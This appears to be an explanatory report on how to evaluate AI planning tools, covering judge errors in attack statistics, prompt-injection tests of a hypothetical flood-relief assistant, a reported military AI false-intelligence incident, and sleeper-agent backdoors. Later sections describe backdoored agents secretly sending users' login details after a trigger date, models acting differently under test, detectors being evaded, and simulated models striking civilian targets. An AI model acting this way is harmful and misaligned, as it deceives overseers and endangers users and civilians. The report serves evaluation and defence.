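False alarms accumulate over repeated tries, just as successes do. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, and an attack counts as successful when any of 300 replies is marked harmful, about 95% of attacks will count as successful even against a model that never misbehaves. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows this effect with an attack that may try up to 10,000 variations of each request. In one comparison, this attack ranked first until the researchers corrected for the judge's precision, and then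 it ranked last.

The same paper audits four judges against 6,642 human labels and finds them only slightly better than chance on replies that another automated judge had already marked as harmful. This result understates their general accuracy, because the sample left out the many refusals that the other judge had correctly marked as safe, and the four judges would probably have done better on those. But the audit also found cases where the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong, so adding more judges of the same kind is not a reliable remedy.

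An equation from Chouldechova and colleagues shows how these errors distort a comparison. If the true success rate is α, the judge finds a share T of the real successes and wrongly accepts a share F of the failures, the average reported rate is

Tα + F(1 − α)

Suppose attacks on two tools both have a true success rate of 50%. The judge marks 76% of successful attacks (T) and 16% of failed attacks (F) as successes on the first tool, and 90% and 30% on the second, perhaps because the second writes longer answers. The judge is right 80% of the time on both tools, but the measured success rate is 46% for the first and 60% for the second, so a buyer would wrongly conclude that the first is safer.

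The bridge case avoids most of this trouble, because ordinary code can check the trucks' weights.

### Why rates from different studies seldom compare

Even with a perfect judge, two studies may count success differently. Chouldechova and colleagues examined an earlier paper that claimed its method succeeded 89% of the time, against 31% for a rival. The new method had 392 chances to produce a harmful answer to each request, while the rival had one. At a 1% chance per try, 392 tries would give about a 98% chance of at least one success, even without a clever method. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated unmodified requests 50 times each, 83% of the requests produced a harmful answer at least once, close to the 88% that another study had reported for the best of 17 elaborate attacks.

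Changing the number of tries can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that rewrites a request with one that wraps it in a science-fiction story. The rewriting attack's success rate was 32 percentage points higher when it could run five separate searches and the story attack was tried only once. When each attack could produce at most five replies, the story attack's success rate was 50 percentage points higher.

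The choice of test cases matters just as much. In *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, Shbita, Hind and colleagues (2026) tested one 8-billion-parameter model on two prompt-injection benchmarks before adding their own defence. Attacks succeeded 96.3% of the time on the first, which hid instructions in ordinary text tasks, and 52.8% on the second, which hid them in replies from an agent's tools. For a third test, they reported "robustness", which is 100% minus the attack success rate, so a reader skimming the paper could mistake a good score for a bad one.

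The flood office can safely make one comparison, between its own assistant before and after a repair, if it keeps the test cases, number of tries and judge the same and does enough runs. If dangerous drafts fall from 7 in 20 runs to 3 in 20, the drop of 20 percentage points has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the repair may have done nothing. With 200 runs before the repair and 200 after, the same drop would have a margin of about 8 points, and the office could be fairly confident that the repair had helped.

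Results from small tests vary in this way even when nothing has changed. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) includes three identical repeats of several tests in which one model tries to deceive another. In one test, attacks succeeded an average of 53.3% of the time for the weakest model, with a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points between repeats. That spread would fit a test of about ten tasks, where a single task changes the result by ten points.

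### Severity scores made for ordinary software

Testers usually give each finding a severity score so that the owner knows what to repair first. The most common method is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a score from 0 to 10. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) sets out the formula for version 3.1, then still the most used version. One part of the formula measures how easy the attack is, based on the attacker's location, the attack's complexity, the permissions it needs and whether another person must do something. The other part measures damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system and its data.

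Neither part includes how often the attack works. This rarely matters much for ordinary software, where a password check that an attacker can bypass today will usually fail in the same way tomorrow. The false bridge limit scores about 6.5, which is medium severity, if the assessor decides that the attacker works over a network, needs no account and must wait for the officer's approval, and that the attack seriously damages only the integrity of the plan. The score is the same whether the attack works in 35% of runs or 1%. Version 3.1 also has no term for physical harm to people, such as a driver whose truck falls into the river.

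An assessor could rate the attack's complexity as high because it is unreliable, which lowers the score to 5.3. But complexity has only two settings, so an attack that succeeds 35% of the time would score the same as one that succeeds 1% of the time. Another assessor might leave complexity at low, and the same paper notes that organisations often score the same flaw differently because they interpret the criteria differently.

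OWASP has proposed the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), an extension of CVSS for AI agents. According to *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, an unsigned web page, version 0.8 appeared in March 2026 and adds factors such as how independently the agent acts and which tools it can use. OWASP intends the score to help an organisation decide whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or withdraw it. CVSS does a poor job of distinguishing a flood assistant that only drafts plans from one that can message drivers by itself, and the new factors would separate the two.

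Autonomy and access to tools mostly affect how much damage a successful attack can do, so the tester should report the success rate next to the score. The head of the office might fix a flaw that has a 1% chance of sending a truck into the river before one that has a 35% chance of making a plan arrive ten minutes late.

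## Bad plans that need no attacker

Even if the flood office repaired every weakness its tester found, the assistant could still produce a bad plan without an attacker. The model may supply a figure that appears in no document, or the plan may not account for a limit that only people on the riverbank know about. A penetration test is poorly suited to finding such faults, partly because the tester may be unable to recognise them.

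### Who can say that a plan is wrong?

A test needs a way to tell right results from wrong ones. Software engineers call the rule or person that decides this a test oracle. For a stolen password, the oracle is simply whether it opens the account. The test-oracle problem arises when no oracle exists or when using one would take too much work. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described the problem in 1982, pointing out that people often write a program because they don't know the answer.

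An office uses a planning assistant for the same reason. Two experienced duty officers could read the same reports and make different but defensible choices. One might prefer boats because they can leave today, while the other might prefer the longer road because trucks carry more.

A single outcome doesn't show whether a plan was good. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), a paper on military decision-support tools, compares some of a commander's questions to a coin toss. Past tosses can show that heads comes up half the time, but they can't reveal the next result. Similarly, a careful plan with a 90% chance of working will sometimes fail, and a careless one may succeed because the rain stopped.

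A tester can use a simulation in place of the real outcome, but then has to trust the simulation. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few military models, other than those based on physics, have ever been properly validated. Testers can check a program that calculates a missile's path against known physical laws, but they have much less to go on when a program predicts how an enemy battalion will react.

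Penetration testers mostly get around the problem by comparing runs with and without an attack, as in the bridge case, using the clean run as the oracle. This detects interference well but misses any mistake that appears in both runs.

### A secure plan that fails

Suppose every account at the flood office is secure, every partner has sent an honest report, and the assistant keeps its trucks off the old bridge. It recommends nine boat trips a day carrying 2 tonnes each, for a total of 18 tonnes, which is exactly what the town's 6,000 people need.

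No document in the store gives the boats' capacity, so the model supplied a plausible number. The real boats carry 1.2 tonnes, so nine trips would deliver 10.8 tonnes. The plan also leaves out the time needed to unload at the destination. Volunteers have to carry the crates up a flight of steps from the water and can move about 1 tonne an hour. In ten hours of daylight they can unload only 10 tonnes, enough for about 3,300 people, even if the boats carry more.

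The duty officer sees "18 tonnes a day, requirement met" and releases the trucks that were waiting to take the longer road. By the time the first evening's count arrives from the landing, the trucks are in another district. Because the officer trusted the total, a shortfall that the office could have fixed overnight lasts for days.

A penetration test of this assistant could produce no findings. Even the ordinary program that checks whether each draft reaches 18 tonnes a day would pass the plan if the program used the draft's figure for the boats' capacity.

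Metamorphic testing is a partial remedy. When nobody knows the right answer, it checks whether answers change as they should when the inputs change. If the tester doubles the town's population, the required tonnage should double. If the tester closes a road, the best route should never get shorter. These checks can run overnight and catch many careless errors, but the boat plan would pass both. Requiring every number to link to a stored document would catch the invented capacity, but not the steps at the landing, which no document mentions.

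A sound plan can also cause harm when people use it outside the conditions it was made for. Suppose the boats really can deliver 18 tonnes a day at the present river level, but five days later the river has dropped, the boats can no longer reach the landing, and the office is still using the plan. Probasco and colleagues give an older example from Herodotus. An oracle told King Croesus that if he attacked the Persians, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and destroyed his own.

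They also describe how software can fail when its surroundings change. A program trained to recognise flooded buildings in aerial images of Houston may do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Sometimes the user can see that the results are worse, but often the output looks as reliable as before. They therefore want developers to test each tool under different conditions and tell users where it performs poorly. Such testing is harder for a general assistant that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence and drafts plans, because users will keep finding tasks that nobody has tested.

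### The Chinese cargo ship

An unchecked AI answer nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen's CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

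Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* summarises CNN's account of the incident. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which went out to military officials.

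The second step may have done as much damage as the first. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that decision-makers are used to treating documents in that format as reliable. A claim that would invite some doubt in a chatbot's answer looks as though someone has already checked it when it appears under official headings.

Four of CNN's sources said the military then moved to intercept the ship, and two said armed personnel were getting ready to board. Aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked at the intelligence more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it. The published accounts do not mention a final order to board.

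No official has publicly confirmed any of this. CNN relied on unnamed sources, one of whom called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it had almost started a war. A defence official told The Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). Several other outlets have repeated the story, but all of them rely on CNN's reporting. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

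The cause of the error is also uncertain. One source described it as a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact, and said that other hallucinations had occurred in the intelligence community. The chatbot might instead have misread a real document or wrongly combined two true reports. The accounts contain no sign that an enemy planted anything.

A penetration test of the chatbot would probably not have prevented the incident, because an authorised analyst asked an ordinary question and received the answer. If the chatbot was a commercial one, a test might have found a separate problem, since secret signals intelligence should not have been on it. However, moving the same model to a secure government network would not have corrected its answer about the cargo.

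### When the reader stops checking

Human review eventually worked, because the officials who closely examined the report stopped the operation. But the claim had already passed the analyst and whoever received the report first. Several of CNN's sources said that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. Some officials also described pressure to produce intelligence faster, and said that the government had no single standard for verifying AI output.

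Automation bias, or over-reliance on machine advice, doesn't only affect beginners. Defense One (2026) describes January research from the Wharton business school in which people who used language models spent less and less time examining the results. They followed the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". The article also describes a February paper from Princeton, which found that chatbots' tendency to agree with users gives people a false sense of confidence. If a duty officer already favours boats, the assistant may therefore favour them too.

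Probasco and colleagues recommend looking at the person and the machine as a single system. In the flood office, evaluators could give duty officers 20 drafts, ten with a serious mistake and ten without, and record which they approve. The test needs sound drafts because an officer who rejects everything catches every mistake but delivers no food. Officers who reject eight of the faulty drafts and one of the sound ones are checking well, while those who reject eight of each distrust the assistant but can't tell when it is wrong. A second group should plan without the assistant, since people also make mistakes on their own.

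### The Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force has compared people and software in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Experts act as the test oracle, judging the finished plans to find any that wouldn't work, whatever the reason.

In the second experiment, DASH 2, the software recommended ways to attack targets. The U.S. Department of War said the software answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams of people alone. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The department described the software's accuracy after two weeks of development as equal to human performance. It also said that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

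That means each vendor produced about 300 solutions to each problem. If 70% of them were valid, about 1,800 of a vendor's 6,000 solutions wouldn't work. Even at 90%, 600 wouldn't work. A person who spent one minute on each solution would need 100 hours to check an hour's output, so the software's speed helps only if something else, with its own way to recognise bad plans, narrows the list first.

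Breaking Defense (2025) put the software's speed at about 400 times that of human staff, but reported that Major General Robert Claude, discussing the results with reporters, said people would have to check the plans "for the foreseeable future". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his caution with the press release a few days earlier, in which a colonel said the trial had "proved" that teaming people with machines was no longer theoretical.

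In the DASH 3 trial at Nellis Air Force Base, 97% of the software's plans reportedly passed as viable, compared with 48% of the plans that people wrote. However, the official account, the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives the 97% figure for "the best in machine-class solutions" and the 48% figure for human performance in general. Comparing the best software with typical people exaggerates the gap. It would be fairer to compare the average software with the average planner, or the best with the best.

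The scenario also put the human planners at a disadvantage. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, told Breaking Defense (2026) that the organisers had made it complex and unfamiliar to strain the participants. Officers planning for an area they know might do much better than 48%. But real wars also produce unfamiliar problems, and the result may be informative about those.

Ohlund also said that his team saw no hallucinations in DASH 3. That is encouraging, but Breaking Defense notes that planning software made subtle errors in other recent Air Force tests. An invented fact is easy to miss when it fits the rest of a plan. A judge who reads the flood assistant's boat plan would see a reasonable route, sensible timings and a total that adds up, and might well rate it viable. To catch the invented capacity, the judge would have to know the boats or check each figure against its source.

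Expert scoring works best when the judges write down their criteria first, score the plans independently and don't know which ones came from software. If two judges disagree on a third of the plans, a difference of a few percentage points between two tools is weak evidence that one is better. The flood office could ask three people with transport experience to score 30 plans this way, including 15 written by its own staff. The judges should mark fatal mistakes separately from matters of taste, because an unusual plan can still work.

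### Testing choices against the laws of war

Evaluators can recognise some mistakes without agreeing on the best plan. The laws of war require forces to distinguish civilian objects from military ones and forbid deliberate attacks on civilian objects. Drinkall's 2025 benchmark of targeting choices uses this rule as a partial oracle. A judge can see that a model has chosen a civilian target without knowing which strike would win the battle.

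Drinkall had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 act as decision-makers in 90 multi-turn simulated crises across three regions. The benchmark counts strikes on civilian objects and on dual-use objects, which serve both civilians and the military. It also scores each strike by how much civilian harm the model was prepared to accept.

All three models attacked civilian objects, even though no attacker had tampered with the models or their information. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such attacks per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. Across the models, the average harm score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

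The rise suggests that the models tend to escalate, which a test of single answers would miss. It may also partly reflect the crises, because the conflict is worse in later turns. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model for such a tool also means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. That seems right, although the figures come from models that have since been replaced and from simulations in which no officer could reject a strike.

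Like other tests based on prohibitions, the benchmark doesn't penalize inaction. A model that refused every strike would get a perfect score but be useless to a commander. The flood office could count drafts that overload a bridge or send a crew out after dark, but an assistant that always recommended waiting would pass. The office would also need a measure such as tonnes delivered to show the effect of doing nothing.

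### Working back from the harm

STPA-Sec starts instead from losses, the outcomes that everyone wants to avoid. Analysts list these first, then list the conditions that could lead to them, and look for causes last. William Young and Nancy Leveson developed the method at MIT in the early 2010s from STPA, a safety analysis method for complex systems such as aircraft.

For the flood office, one loss is townspeople becoming ill from lack of water. The dangerous condition is that the town has less than a day's supply and no delivery on its way. The analysts draw a diagram of who controls what. In this diagram, the duty officer sends boats and trucks, the assistant advises the officer, and the crews report back. The analysts then use four standard prompts to ask how each decision in the diagram could create the dangerous condition.

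| How a decision can cause harm | Example in the flood office |
|---|---|
| Nobody makes it when it is needed | The officer waits for a better plan while the town's water runs out |
| Someone makes it when it is unsafe | The officer relies on boats that can't carry the required load |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The officer releases the trucks before the boats have delivered a full day's supplies |
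| It ends too soon or continues too long | The office keeps using boats after the river has dropped |

In the last step, the analysts look for the causes of each example. The officer might release the trucks too early because the screen shows planned tonnes instead of delivered tonnes, because the landing crew's radio has failed, or because someone has sent a false delivery report. Ordinary STPA concentrates on accidents, and STPA-Sec adds deliberate acts such as the false report.

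The analysis leads to a simple rule: the office holds the trucks until the landing crew has counted a full day's delivery. This rule protects the town from the invented boat capacity and the steps at the landing, even if the analysts thought of neither. It also protects against false delivery reports, provided the crew sends its count through a channel outsiders can't use.

STPA-Sec avoids much of the oracle problem because it doesn't require anyone to identify the best plan. But it needs people who understand the work, and it doesn't estimate how often a mistake will occur. Two teams could also draw different diagrams and find different dangers. The office would still need trials with real officers to learn whether they follow the rule when another district is asking for the trucks.

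### Would an attacker use the same weaknesses?

A penetration tester could object that these faults do belong in a security test, because attackers could exploit them. An enemy who knows that a chatbot mixes public information with secret intelligence could publish a false story about a ship's cargo. Someone who knows that the flood assistant guesses missing figures could delete the boats' data sheet to make it guess. Over-reliance helps every such attacker, because a planted error does no harm until a person acts on it.

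The objection holds where an attacker can trigger the fault or predict it well enough to benefit. Attacks on the planning step already depend on a model's ordinary habits, such as settling early on one view of a problem, so a tester who ignores those habits will underestimate the attacks. Security tests can also reveal faults that no attacker caused. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment, for example, models replied without being asked even when the emails were honest.

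A threat model built on motives would miss faults that benefit nobody. The haulage employee wants more business and has no reason to make the assistant overestimate a boat, but the assistant could do so on any day when a data sheet is missing. Penetration testers also search for the worst cases, because an attacker needs only one input that works. To learn how often ordinary requests go wrong, evaluators need a representative set of those requests, which would be a poor place to look for attacks.

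Attacks and innocent faults also need different repairs. If the tester finds that partners can supply a false boat capacity, the office can restrict who may enter capacities. The model may then have no figure and invent one, so the security repair could make this innocent fault more common. The retest should therefore include cases where information is missing but nobody is attacking.

The tester will already have plans from runs without an attack, and normally uses them only for comparison. Someone who knows the boats and the landing could read 20 of them in an afternoon, and the office should put any mistakes they find in the same report as the attacks.

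## What a clean test result does and does not show

Suppose the tester spends two weeks on the flood assistant and reports a few outdated programs but nothing serious. The head of the office wants to approve the assistant before the autumn rains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns against treating such a result as proof of low risk, because bugs often escape testers, especially those with little access or few resources. To get from "testers found nothing serious" to "the tool is safe enough to use", the head of the office has to assume five things:

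1. The testers searched where attackers would.
2. They had at least the attackers' skill, time and access.
3. The version they tested is the one in use.
4. The tool behaves in use as it did under test.
5. The testers would have noticed a successful attack.

A clean result still counts for something. Let p be the chance, before the test, that the tool has a serious weakness, and d the chance that the test would find it. After a clean result, the chance that the tool has a serious weakness is

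p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

If a tool has a 60% chance of containing a vulnerability before testing, and the test has a 70% chance of finding it if it exists, a clean result lowers the chance that the tool is vulnerable to 31%. If the test has only a 20% chance of finding it, the tool still has a 55% chance of being vulnerable after a clean result. A narrow or hurried search is less likely to find a vulnerability, and a later change to the tool may make the result irrelevant.

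### Where the testers looked

A language model accepts any text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> possible inputs of just ten tokens. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of them, so someone has to choose which ones to test.

The type of harm testers are told to look for can affect the result almost as much as the choice of model. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) had one language model attack five targets under 45 versions of the instructions, for 22,500 attacks in total. Naming a different type of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a different target model. Against one well-guarded model, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions asked for physical harm in general, but only 5.3% when they named a particular poison. The attacker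 was a program, so human testers might respond differently to the instructions. Still, a clean result from a test for leaked medical records is unlikely to show much about other types of harm.

Even a test with many successful attacks may have searched narrowly. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a comparison of two automated searches, one that kept refining attacks that had worked and one that kept exploring new ones. The refining search had a higher attack success rate, 45.5% against 40.0%, but found only 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while the exploring search found 81. The paper also cites a result in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an automated attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in 36% when the attacker was limited to one technique, disguising planted text as a new turn in the conversation.

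Damianakis and Psounis express the problem as an inequality:

min<sub>c ∈ S</sub> R<sub>c</sub> ≥ min<sub>c ∈ C</sub> R<sub>c</sub>

C is the set of all attack types, S is the set that the testers tried, and R<sub>c</sub> is the share of scenarios in which the tool withstands the best attacks of type c. Suppose the flood assistant withstands hidden instructions in 98% of scenarios, false source labels in 90% and false weight limits in 65%. Testers who don't try false weight limits will report a worst case of 90%, but an attacker can still use them, and the tool will withstand them in only 65% of scenarios.

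Nobody can try every input to a conventional program either, so testers divide the inputs into groups that the program should treat alike and try a few from each. Damianakis and Psounis do something similar with a catalogue of 34 injection techniques, counting how many succeed at least once. This is a sensible way to measure coverage, but the catalogue leaves out false statements such as the bridge limit. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the population a threat model describes and the one a system serves, and compares it to the exclusion of women from medical trials. Automated testers outperform people on fixed benchmarks, but a benchmark of office emails won't include data from a river gauge.

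The office can ask for a grid of entry points and attack types that shows the number of attempts in each cell, including cells with none. It can also reduce what needs testing. CSET suggests closely restricting what a model can do, so that testers only have to check those boundaries. For example, if bridge limits can enter only through a form with a number, a date and an engineer's login, a tester can check the form thoroughly. Repeating the test may add little. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) points out that coverage doesn't necessarily grow if the organisers assemble the team in the same way. A second team might include a truck driver or a river engineer.

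### Skill, time and access

A clean result may reflect the tester's limits. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) reports that a simple automated tester found no working attacks in three minutes, while an enhanced version found five in the same time. Three copies of the simple tester, running for one minute each, found three attacks. These numbers are small enough for luck to matter, but an owner who saw only the first run would have seen a clean result. CodeWall says earlier testers had also missed the flaw in McKinsey's Lilli.

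*The Attacker Moves Second* shows that defences can stop most fixed attacks and still fail against an attacker who adapts to them. Two of the defences it tested try to keep the model focused on the user's request, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but an automated search that adapted to each one succeeded more than 95% of the time. Human participants also found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second.

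Two testers working for two weeks provide 20 working days, while a hostile state that assigns ten people for a year has more than 2,000. The state's team can also wait for new techniques and keep trying an attack that works once in a hundred attempts. A test with 300 failed attempts can't rule out such an attack.

The flood office can reasonably reply that no hostile state is interested in its trucks. Its tester also has the standing instructions, a diagram of the software and immediate feedback on every attempt, which the haulage employee lacks. If a skilled tester can't get a truck onto the bridge, an employee who sends one report a day and never sees the draft will probably fail too. This reply holds only for the attackers in the threat model. A military planning staff could not use it, because hostile states would be interested in its plans.

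Giving testers more access is usually easier than giving them more time, so owners should grant more access than they expect attackers to have. CSET also suggests testing the model with and without its safeguards. If 90 of 200 false reports succeed with a filter off and none succeed with it on, the clean result depends entirely on the filter, and an attacker with more time may find a way around it.

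### Changes after the test

CSET notes that test results may differ if the model, its safeguards or the testing team changes. The flood office's supplier might update the model without the office noticing. A developer can rewrite a standing instruction in a minute, and new reports change the document store every hour. In the Emerging Evaluations Project's log test, the disguised attack often worked with ten entries but never with fifty. A tester who tried only fifty would have reported no problem.

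Training a model to resist some attacks can make it more vulnerable to others. Damianakis and Psounis cite Anthropic's finding that training a model to recognise injections in tools' replies made early versions more likely to follow instructions hidden in text that a user pastes. In another study they cite, developers trained a model against attacks that mostly followed two patterns. An unfamiliar kind of attack then succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

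Freezing everything would block updates that often fix known flaws, and repeating the full test every month under a new two-week contract would cost more than many tools are worth. A cheaper arrangement is to use a dated version of the model if the supplier offers one, require notice before it changes, and run automatic checks after every update. A clean test leaves no successful attacks to put in those checks, so the tester should hand over the failed ones, because a false report that failed in June may succeed in September. The office should bring the tester back for larger changes, such as a new model or permission for the tool to send messages. It can't freeze its documents, but it can repeat the checks with reports from a quiet night, a busy flood and a day when the partners contradict one another.

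### Backdoors that stay quiet

A tool may also behave differently in use because its model can tell that it is being tested, as some models can, or because it contains a backdoor whose trigger never appeared in the test. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated such backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to be helpful during evaluation and harmful when the context changed, for example when the instructions gave a different year (*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, 2026). The backdoors survived the usual safety training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) adds that training a model against attacks can teach it to hide its trigger better.

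In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) put a similar backdoor into agents. The agents worked normally before a chosen year. Once that year began, they also sent the user's login details to an outsider in at least 99.6% of requests, without mentioning it in their replies. Scores on 18 standard benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor. A tester who finished just before that year began could honestly have reported a clean result for an agent that would soon start stealing login details.

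Researchers have since developed several ways to look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that exploits the fact that backdoored models tend to repeat fragments of the data used to plant the backdoor. The scanner collects these fragments and looks for ones that dominate the model's attention and make its output unusually predictable. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor.

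According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor that made the flood assistant favour one haulage firm in plans that were worded differently each time would be harder to find.

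Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of such leaked data in a backdoored model they had trained. Their own method trains a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and look for where their activity differs. These differences point to the subject of the trigger, but not its exact words. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant prompts came first, the method scored 0.40 on a copy of a sleeper agent, while random order scored 0.17. However, the researchers had added some prompts close to the triggers by hand, assuming that any large collection would contain similar ones.

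A defender can also search for the trigger in the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compared small suspect models with the trusted models they came from and identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. The method failed every time when the attacker trained the model to evade it, and the backdoor still worked perfectly. Haselhorst and colleagues report that their own method withstood an attacker who knew about it, but they tried only one kind of evasion.

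Some detectors work only once the bad behaviour begins. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) compares a model's answers with a safe baseline and regularly tests it on questions with known answers. The reported accuracy of 92.5% is weak evidence because it comes from the method's own developers. Pallakonda and colleagues instead check every tool call before it runs. Their monitor caught all the malicious calls, but those calls all had the same content. It also wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls, which would mean about five false alarms a day if the flood assistant made 300 calls a day. The monitor would miss a backdoor that only changed the recommended route, because such a backdoor would make no suspicious call.

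*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives the strongest reason for optimism. If an attacker can teach a model to recognise triggers by planting labelled examples, a defender can learn the same rule. But the defender needs the model's weights and as many labelled trigger examples as the attacker used, and the flood office has neither. Khilar also cites proofs that, in certain kinds of network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection.

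For most offices, the practical protection is to get the model from a supplier that controls its training and ask that supplier for a backdoor scan. The tester can also set the test copy's clock forward and use the office's real place names, in case a date or place name triggers the backdoor. Limits on connected programs help even if every scan misses the backdoor, because an assistant that can't contact outside addresses can't send passwords to them.

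### Successes that nobody notices

The test-oracle problem undermines the last of the five assumptions, since a bad plan can look sound. With Pallakonda and colleagues' agents, a tester who reads only the replies and not the record of tool calls can miss even an obvious theft.

An office can measure d by having a colleague hide ten weaknesses in the test copy without telling the tester. If the tester finds six of them and no other weaknesses, d is roughly 60%. With the earlier p of 60%, the chance that a serious weakness remains is about 38%. That figure is probably too low, because the planted weaknesses are ones that somebody in the office could think of.

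### Why testing is still worth paying for

These doubts don't apply to a successful attack. CSET notes that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can't prove that there are none. If one false report leads to a draft that sends a loaded truck over the old bridge, the head of the office can tell there is a problem without a coverage grid or a confidence interval.

A demonstration also leads owners to fix flaws, as it did with Lilli, and corrects what they believe about their tools. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested defences that mostly had published attack success rates near zero. Buyers had little reason to doubt those rates until adaptive attacks raised them above 90% for most of the defences tested.

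### The call for a shared register

Some hackers doubt that repeated exercises make AI safer. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* titles its chapter on the subject "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". At the conference it covers, nearly 500 people tested an AI model, and the organisers paid 48 of them a total of $7,850. Sven Cattell, who leads the conference's AI Village, argues there that developers don't describe clearly enough what their models are meant to do, so public testers can't say what counts as a failure. He adds that no organisation can cover every input and that a small team will always miss some uses.

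In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a winner of the exercise describes having the same difficulty at first in telling a vulnerability from a flaw. The breakthrough was to attack the model card, the developer's description of the model, rather than the model itself. An equivalent description of the flood assistant might state that it never sends a truck over a bridge that can't bear the truck's weight. A single draft that does so is a flaw, even if nobody attacked the assistant.

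Cattell wants developers to state permitted uses and restrictions first, then accept reports of flaws continuously and pay for good ones. Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025) reports that the organisers want a system for tracking AI flaws similar to Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the register of software flaws that MITRE runs. The case for a common register is strong when many organisations share a model. One might have warned Google about the training-data flaw that OpenAI had already fixed. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) defends large public programmes as a way to cover more of the possible harms, and points out that few people have tried to run one.

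CVE lists some AI flaws, including the one used in the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. That flaw was in a particular product, and Microsoft could fix it. A model's tendency to accept a false weight limit is harder to list, because it has no simple patch and could affect every tool built on the model. MITRE's ATLAS lists attacks but not the known flaws of each model version, so a flood office that wants to know what others have found in its model still has to ask the supplier.

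### What to ask for beside the test report

An official who must approve a tool should ask for the following documents.

| Document | What it should show | Reason to hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of use | What the tool may do, what it must never do, and when staff must plan without it | It promises "planning support" and names no limits |
| Coverage grid | Attempts for each entry point and type of attack, including the empty cells | It gives only a total number of attacks |
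| Effort record | The testers' hours, skills and access, and how many planted weaknesses they found | Nobody with knowledge of the work took part |
| Version record | The exact model, instructions, filters, documents and permissions tested, and every change since | It gives only the product's name |
| Supplier's statement | Who trained the model, who can change it, and how anyone checked it for backdoors | The supplier answers only that the model is "secure" |
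| Sample logs | The documents retrieved and the calls made for several drafts | They contain only the model's own summary |
| Trials with staff | How often users caught bad plans and rejected good ones | The vendor's employees were the users |

Rosen and Anderson-Samways would make a named individual accountable for each military engagement in which AI recommends targets or lethal force. They also suggest that the Pentagon require readable records of a system's reasoning and a statement of where that reasoning can't be interpreted. These records can help a reviewer, but the accountable individual should compare them with the software's logs, since a model's account of its work may leave out something important.

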